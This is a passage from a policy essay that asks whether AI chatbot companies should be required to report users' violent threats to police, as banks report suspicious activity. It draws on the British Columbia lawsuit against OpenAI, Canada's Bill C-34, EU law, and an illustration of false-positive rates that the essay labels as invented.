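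British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California on 21 September 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has applied the duty to warn at the centre of the case to an AI company. California courts have long required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens, but a therapist knows the patient and has a professional relationship with them. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand over the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). In October, the company asked a court to review the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

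### Would a duty to report work like bank reporting?

Online companies have one reporting duty much like the banks'. When they find apparent child sexual abuse material, US law requires them to report it to a national clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent it 126,597 reports and Anthropic sent 15,079. About 84% of Anthropic's came from hash matches, which show that a file is a copy of a known image, so a reviewer has little to judge. A violent conversation, like an unusual payment, is harder to judge because the same words can come from an attacker, a frightened person or a crime writer.

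EU law imposes a broader duty. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of something that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content.

Since the shooting, Canada has been debating a duty to report threats to the police. Its Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and chatbots. Fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary. But the bill as introduced in June contains no such duty. The text published by the Parliament of Canada would require social media companies to disclose their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and how often they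 did so. A similar section covers chatbots, according to The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, a critical commentary. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff.

The Government of British Columbia (2026) welcomed the bill but complained that it lacked the clear national reporting threshold the province had asked for. The province has also asked for changes to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). By contrast, Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, argued against regulating chatbots through the law's failed predecessor. The Epoch Times commentary warned that people would stop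 asking about extremism, crime or their own mental health if they feared the police might read the conversation. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), committee hearings were almost over by 5 December and amendments were due in the new year.

A duty backed by large fines could lead AI companies to file defensive reports, as banks do. Suppose, for example, that a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom will discuss an attack and then carry it out. Software flags 40 of them, along with one in 100,000 of the other users, or about 5,000 people. The table shows what two sets of reviewers might do with those flags.

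| Reviewers' standard | Future attackers reported | Other people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 250 |
| Report when in doubt | 38 | 2,500 |

Under the looser standard, the police would receive reports on eight more attackers and 2,250 more people who are not attackers, or about 280 for each attacker. Many people would accept that ratio if each report on an attacker stopped an attack. However, the police would have nine times as many reports and less time for each, much as Dutch analysts cannot read most of what banks send them. The figures are invented, and the real trade-off could be much better or worse, depending on how well reviewers can distinguish attackers from other people and what officers do with the reports.

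A suspicious activity report can be useful years after a bank files it, but a warning about an attack is useful only if someone acts on it quickly, which may mean sending police to the user's home. Unlike most bank customers, an innocent chatbot user could therefore learn of the report in a frightening way. OpenAI gave this as a reason for restraint when it told the *Globe and Mail* that too many referrals could distress young people. A rule that copied the banks' standard of mere suspicion would harm innocent people more than it does in banking. The stronger proposal is a narrow duty to report credible threats to life, even when the user has not named a target or date.

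### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Banks need a licence, and supervisors can send examiners to inspect their files, as they did at U.S. Bank. No comparable examiner checks how AI companies handle threats, so what the public knows about the Tumbler Ridge account comes from OpenAI's statements, leaks to journalists and litigation. Canada's bill would narrow this gap by letting the new commission summon witnesses and demand documents. But a supervisor who looked only for missed threats could push companies to report too much, as the Dutch central bank thinks it may have done with banks.

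The law also requires banks to keep their reports secret. Platforms and AI developers are free to tell most users why they were banned, and EU law often requires it, so they have less excuse than banks for a vague notice. They may still want to withhold details that would help people evade detection. Canada's bill would forbid social media companies from telling a user that they had reported her content to the police, but would still require them to tell her what they had done with the content. US regulators made a similar distinction for banks in September.

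Losing a bank account usually does more harm than losing a chatbot account. Someone without a bank account may be unable to receive wages or pay rent, while a banned chatbot user can often switch to a competitor the same day. It therefore makes sense to let software close an ordinary chatbot account with less prior checking than a bank account needs. But the Appeals Centre points out that a suspended social media account can cut off a person's income and contact with friends, and a small firm that has built its product on one developer's model could lose its business. For these users, a 65-day wait, the Centre's average, may be as damaging as a frozen bank account.

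The share of false alerts depends on how rare the target is, so the banks' 95% figure does not carry over to other systems. Most flags could be right when software looks for spam accounts that one person has opened by the thousand, but nearly all will be wrong when it looks for future killers among hundreds of millions of users. In the example above, the software flagged only one harmless user in 100,000, yet more than 99% of its flags were false. If a company reported one error rate for both kinds of ban, that rate would mostly depend on how much spam it had removed.
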